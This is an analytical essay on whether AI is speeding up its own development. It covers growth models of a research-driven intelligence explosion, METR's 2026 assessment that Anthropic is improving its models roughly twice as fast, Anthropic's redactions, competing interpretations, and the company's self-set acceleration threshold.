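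A minimum generation time rules out infinite growth in a finite time, but not acceleration. Suppose each round takes three months, and successive rounds make AI 2, 4 and 16 times better. AI would be 128 times better after nine months, and its growth would be much faster than exponential. This requires each round to bring a larger gain than the last. Ord shows that if the gains stay the same size, only shorter rounds can speed up progress, and that acceleration ends once the rounds can't get any shorter.

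### A century of progress in a decade

Research feedback within AI would matter far more if it spread to other technologies. In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold, roughly doubling every year, to fit a century of general technological progress into ten years. They later round this up to 1,000-fold.

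This large number follows from the growth model. Research effort has grown by about 4% a year, or about 50-fold over a century. Making the same progress in a tenth of the time requires the same 50-fold growth, plus enough extra effort to go ten times as fast throughout. With a λ of 0.75, going ten times as fast takes about 21.5 times the effort. The total increase is therefore 50 times 21.5, or about 1,100-fold, which is close to their rounded figure.

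They expect AI to supply this easily. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs stop growing and that AI doesn't accelerate its own progress. Even then, once AI research effort matches the total effort of human researchers, it grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold in ten years. In their model, that is enough for more than three centuries of progress.

The main objection is that most technologies depend on physical experiments. Engineers have to build a pilot plant, for example, before they can test it. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress, and they raise the required growth in effort from 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold to allow for it. They also argue that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some tests with simulations. They point out that overall progress is an average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics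 and computer science could make up for slow ones in medicine.

Jones disagrees about the average. An economy needs food, energy, transport and health care together, so he expects the slowest fields to hold back the total, just as the slowest tasks hold back a single research project. Both sides cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. MacAskill and Moorhouse use it to show how much AI can add to science, since it has predicted more than 200 million structures, while Jones uses it to show how little a huge gain on one task does for drug development as a whole.

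The tenfold allowance is also the weakest step in the estimate. It fits a model in which enough extra thinking can always make up for missing experiments. Suppose instead that thinking makes up 70% of research and that nothing can speed up the physical 30%. Research would then go at most 3.3 times faster, and a century of progress would take at least 30 years, however much AI effort grew. If laboratories could spend the money they saved on more experiments, and those experiments worked as well in parallel as in sequence, Jones's version of the calculation would allow an 11-fold speed-up, and the same century of progress would take about nine years.

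MacAskill and Moorhouse also tested a less favourable assumption about parallel work, in which the pace of progress rises only with the logarithm of effort, much as Naam suggests. A ten-millionfold increase in effort then speeds up progress by a factor of about 13. That is still enough for a century of progress in a decade, but the calculation leaves out that ideas get harder to find. They concede that the case no longer seems clear once they include this.

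Their forecast is therefore most plausible for fields where experiments run on computers. In drug development, where most of the money already goes to human trials, a tenfold speed-up would require faster or far fewer trials, which no amount of AI research effort guarantees.

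## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Most of the evidence on whether research feedback has begun is inside AI companies, where outsiders rarely see it. Anthropic let METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, work at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They studied unpublished data on test scores, training computation, headcount and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews with employees. METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free during the work.

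METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, such as a coding problem with a clear right answer. METR is very uncertain about this figure and would not be surprised if the true one were 1.3 or 3 times.

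### How METR measured the acceleration

The main public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The data include models that the public can't use. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, codenamed Models 2, 3 and 4, between July and October. Including the internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. It also makes it harder to argue that there was a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace, which Zvi points out is a possible reading of the released models alone.

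The confidence interval assumes that METR analysed the data in the right way. Other reasonable ways of analysing it gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny, though most were close to two. When METR included models from all developers, it got only 1.4. Models are also nearing the maximum scores on the benchmarks behind the AECI, which leaves less room to measure further gains.

METR says it is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic was already using more computation every year before October 2025. Steady growth in computation produces steady progress, so computation could explain a change of pace only if it had started growing faster. METR saw Anthropic's figures for many parts of training, so it can judge this much better than outsiders, who have to estimate them.

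METR guesses that AI causes most of the present acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, this share implies that without AI the company would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. There is little public evidence for the 80% figure. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI), Rodriguez cites the timing as evidence of AI's role, since scores began to climb faster in October 2025, around when Claude became able to write code for hours on its own. But METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the timing is weak evidence. Rodriguez's better argument is that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up but would not explain why it has lasted.

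### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. It admits that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

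Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but says that revealing what drives the speed-up would help competitors go faster too. This is plausible, since a list of the methods that worked would save a competitor many failed experiments. Withholding the information also benefits Anthropic commercially, as McCandlish acknowledges.

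METR had reason to be careful about what it wrote, since it notes that it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computation between safety and making models more capable. An assessment that nobody else can check deserves less weight than one with published data, even when the assessors are competent and independent, though none of this suggests that METR's conclusions are wrong.

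### How much research a doubled pace would take

METR's staff had not expected to find much acceleration. According to the German reprint of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, they reasoned that research has diminishing returns and much of AI progress comes from growing computation, so a marked speed-up would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs.

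The growth model gives a rough estimate of that increase. Suppose research effort had been growing threefold a year, roughly midway between the growth of staff and the growth of training computation. Cumulative effort would then also triple each year. To progress 1.9 times as fast for a year, a company would need 1.9 times as many doublings of cumulative effort, so cumulative effort would have to grow by a factor of 3^1.9, or about eight. Research effort during that year would have to average about 3.5 times what the old trend implied.

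That calculation assumes all progress comes from research. If half of progress normally comes from larger training runs, and those runs keep growing at the old rate, the whole acceleration has to come from research, which would have to speed up much more than the calculation implies.

| Pace compared with the old rate | Average effort needed, if all progress comes from research | Average effort needed, if half comes from larger runs |
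|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.2 times the old trend | 1.4 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.1 times |
| 1.9 times | 3.5 times | 10 times |
| 2.9 times | 12 times | 97 times |

The figures don't depend on r, because r affects the old pace and the new one in the same proportion. They assume that no effort is duplicated, and would be higher if some were. The top of METR's range looks very unlikely on this calculation, at least if larger runs matter as much as smaller ones did. A pace of 1.9 times is possible only if AI has already made Anthropic's research effort several times larger.

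### How much AI helps Anthropic's researchers

Anthropic's staff believe AI is already speeding up its own development. The Indian Express reports that in informal polls and interviews, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. That is twice the gain they reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 METR trial (abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or disallowed for each task. Afterwards they thought AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. The slowdown is out of date because the models of early 2025 were far weaker than today's, but the programmers' misjudgement is still a good reason to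 distrust such estimates. In May, METR (2026) similarly criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

The amount of code that Anthropic produces is a more objective measure. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's software as in 2024. Kwa (2026) infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher gets done, though this is a personal view that others at METR dispute.

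This inference is not straightforward, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. Suppose coding once took half of a researcher's time, and every experiment needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding took no time, the researcher could spend all their time on the other work and run twice as many experiments, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold increase in code is therefore impossible if the ratio is fixed, so researchers must be using extra code in place of other work, for example by trying an idea instead of spending a day thinking about whether to try it. In a standard economic model that allows this substitution and gives coding and other work equal weight, eight times the code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8.

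Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before. Anthropic itself says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If the same job now takes twice as many lines, the real increase in code is fourfold and researchers get twice as much done. If it takes four times as many, they get only 1.4 times as much done.

Even a 2.8-fold gain per researcher is less than the table requires for a pace of 1.9 times. If people supply half of research effort and computation the other half, that gain raises total effort by √2.8, or about 1.7 times, which is more consistent with a pace of 1.4 times than 1.9. But Kwa's estimate leaves out everything AI does besides coding, such as suggesting experiments and interpreting their results, and it predates Anthropic's most recent internal models.

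Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, which covers more than code, estimates that the share of the company's AI research led by Claude rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If Claude did this 26% instantly and helped with nothing else, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. Naam notes that Claude leads or collaborates on more than 90% of tasks. If it also halved the time needed for the roughly 64% on which it collaborates, research would go about 2.4 times as fast, and more than half of the time saved would come from helping people. Anthropic's researchers likewise told METR that most of the speed-up comes from AI assistance.

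Todd extends the index's trend and concludes that Claude could lead most of Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This is possible, but the index has so far recorded no research task that Claude completed entirely on its own. The work people still do is also probably the hardest to hand over, so a few months of rapid growth are a weak basis for predicting when Claude will take over the last of it.

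### Naam's case from OpenAI's research tasks

In September, two months before METR's assessment, Naam argued that AI's self-improvement is too weak to cause runaway progress. He relied on OpenAI's records of how often its agents finish researchers' tasks without help. The agents succeeded on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they reached an 80% success rate only on tasks of up to about 15 minutes. July's results were similar to the average for the whole period, so he saw no acceleration.

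This is far below what benchmarks suggest. Naam estimates from GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI score that it should manage four-hour tasks at the same success rate. The real figure is 15 minutes, one sixteenth of that. He accepts that OpenAI's tasks differ from METR's, but a gap this large is good evidence that ordinary research is much harder for AI than test tasks are.

The claim that progress isn't accelerating is less convincing, since OpenAI's figures up to October show rapid improvement on longer tasks. An 80% threshold can also understate progress, because some failures on short tasks may come from unclear instructions or broken software that a better model can't fix. And an agent can speed up research without finishing a task alone. If it does most of an afternoon's work and needs two corrections, OpenAI counts that as a task needing help, but the researcher may still have saved several hours.

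Naam's data on unaided work are therefore compatible with METR's finding. METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though Anthropic's researchers see early signs that it soon might.

The two conflict more directly over how strong the feedback is. Naam puts it at between a tenth and a fifth of the strength it would need to sustain itself. In the growth model's condition for acceleration, that threshold is 1, so if Naam means the same quantity, its value today is between 0.1 and 0.2. Call this value *k*. An improvement then leads to a further improvement *k* times as large, which leads to another *k*² times as large, and so on. In the long run, feedback multiplies the pace of progress by

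1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*)

If *k* is between 0.1 and 0.2, as Naam estimates, AI would make progress only 11% to 25% faster. In METR's central estimate, progress is 2 times as fast as it used to be and would be 1.2 times as fast without AI, so AI makes it 67% faster. That makes *k* 0.4, two to four times Naam's figure but still well below 1. Even if the pace had tripled and AI caused 80% of that acceleration, *k* would be only about 0.5.

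METR's report therefore suggests that Naam underestimates the feedback, but it doesn't refute his conclusion that the feedback can't yet sustain itself. The calculation is rough, because one year is too short to show a long-run effect. The true value would be higher if recent models have not yet had their full effect on research, and lower if much of the speed-up came from researchers adopting coding agents, which can happen only once. Cunningham, Wu and colleagues also found that the feedback is growing but still too weak to sustain itself.

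How long Naam's conclusion stays true depends on whether anything limits the feedback as AI takes on more of the work. METR looked for limits on algorithmic progress, data, and computation for training and for experiments. It found no evidence that any of these would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and it sees a significant risk that progress will accelerate further. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and METR says it isn't confident in its current view. A year is also a short period over which to look for limits. Drug companies kept approvals steady for decades by spending more, and a company whose computation and AI workforce are growing quickly could likewise take some time to notice that each unit of effort was yielding less.

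### A jump, a benchmark effect or a lasting change

According to Rodriguez, Toby Ord raises the most serious objection to METR's figure. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs tend to bring a one-time jump in ability. If the line through Anthropic's scores allows for such a jump, the scores have risen only about 1.4 times as fast as before. The steady gains would then be worth 1.4 years of progress at the old rate and the jump roughly another six months, which together give the 1.9 that METR found.

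Ord's reading can be right even if Anthropic's training computation grew no faster on average. A company may train several models of similar size and then a far larger one. If computation grows fourfold a year on average but in 16-fold jumps every other year, progress will look unusually fast in the years with a jump and unusually slow in the others. METR may have allowed for this using Anthropic's data, but outsiders can't check. If the pace is 1.4 times and AI still causes 80% of the acceleration, *k* falls to about 0.2, which is within Naam's range.

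Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic let it publish. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This is a reasonable defence of METR, but outsiders who can't see that evidence still have little basis for choosing between 1.4 and 1.9.

The figure of 1.4 for all developers together is a separate result that happens to match Ord's. METR offers two explanations for it. Anthropic may have made unusually slow progress before October 2025 and then caught up, in which case 1.4 is the better guide to how fast frontier AI is advancing. Or other companies may have tuned their models more closely to popular tests, which could have inflated their earlier gains and made the later acceleration look smaller than it was. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked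 METR's result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but was convinced. However, Epoch AI's public index has risen at a fairly steady rate since late 2024, with nothing close to a doubling. Anthropic's unreleased models could explain some of the difference, since the public index can't include them.

The gains may also be confined to well-specified tasks. Companies can most easily train models on problems that a computer can grade, and the AECI consists mostly of such problems. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 a harder task: answering the research questions behind unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to estimate a success rate, and Anthropic now has better models, but these cases illustrate how an AI system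 could do well on coding tests and still be a poor judge of what an experiment shows.

A speed-up limited to such tasks would still matter for AI research, because much of that research consists of writing code and running experiments that a computer can score. Test scores can also fail to reflect progress. Rodriguez reports that METR observed that AI's mathematics scores have not begun to improve much faster, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

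The public evidence supports an acceleration at Anthropic of between 1.4 and 2 times, with AI as a substantial cause. Results from the next few models should narrow this range. If Mythos was a one-time jump, scores should rise more slowly after it than METR's trend implies. If AI's contribution is still growing, scores should match or exceed that trend even without another unusually large training run.

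### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold of two years of progress in one year. By the time it crosses that threshold, it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring what happens inside its own AI development. Its public risk report in August said that AI had sped up progress significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was only just under two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. The margin of error is too wide for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, so the public wording made the result sound more reassuring than it was.

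METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may plausibly have crossed the warning line by then.

McCandlish said on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks". Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated, in a filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed the threshold. The company bases this on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It says only that it is evaluating the implications.
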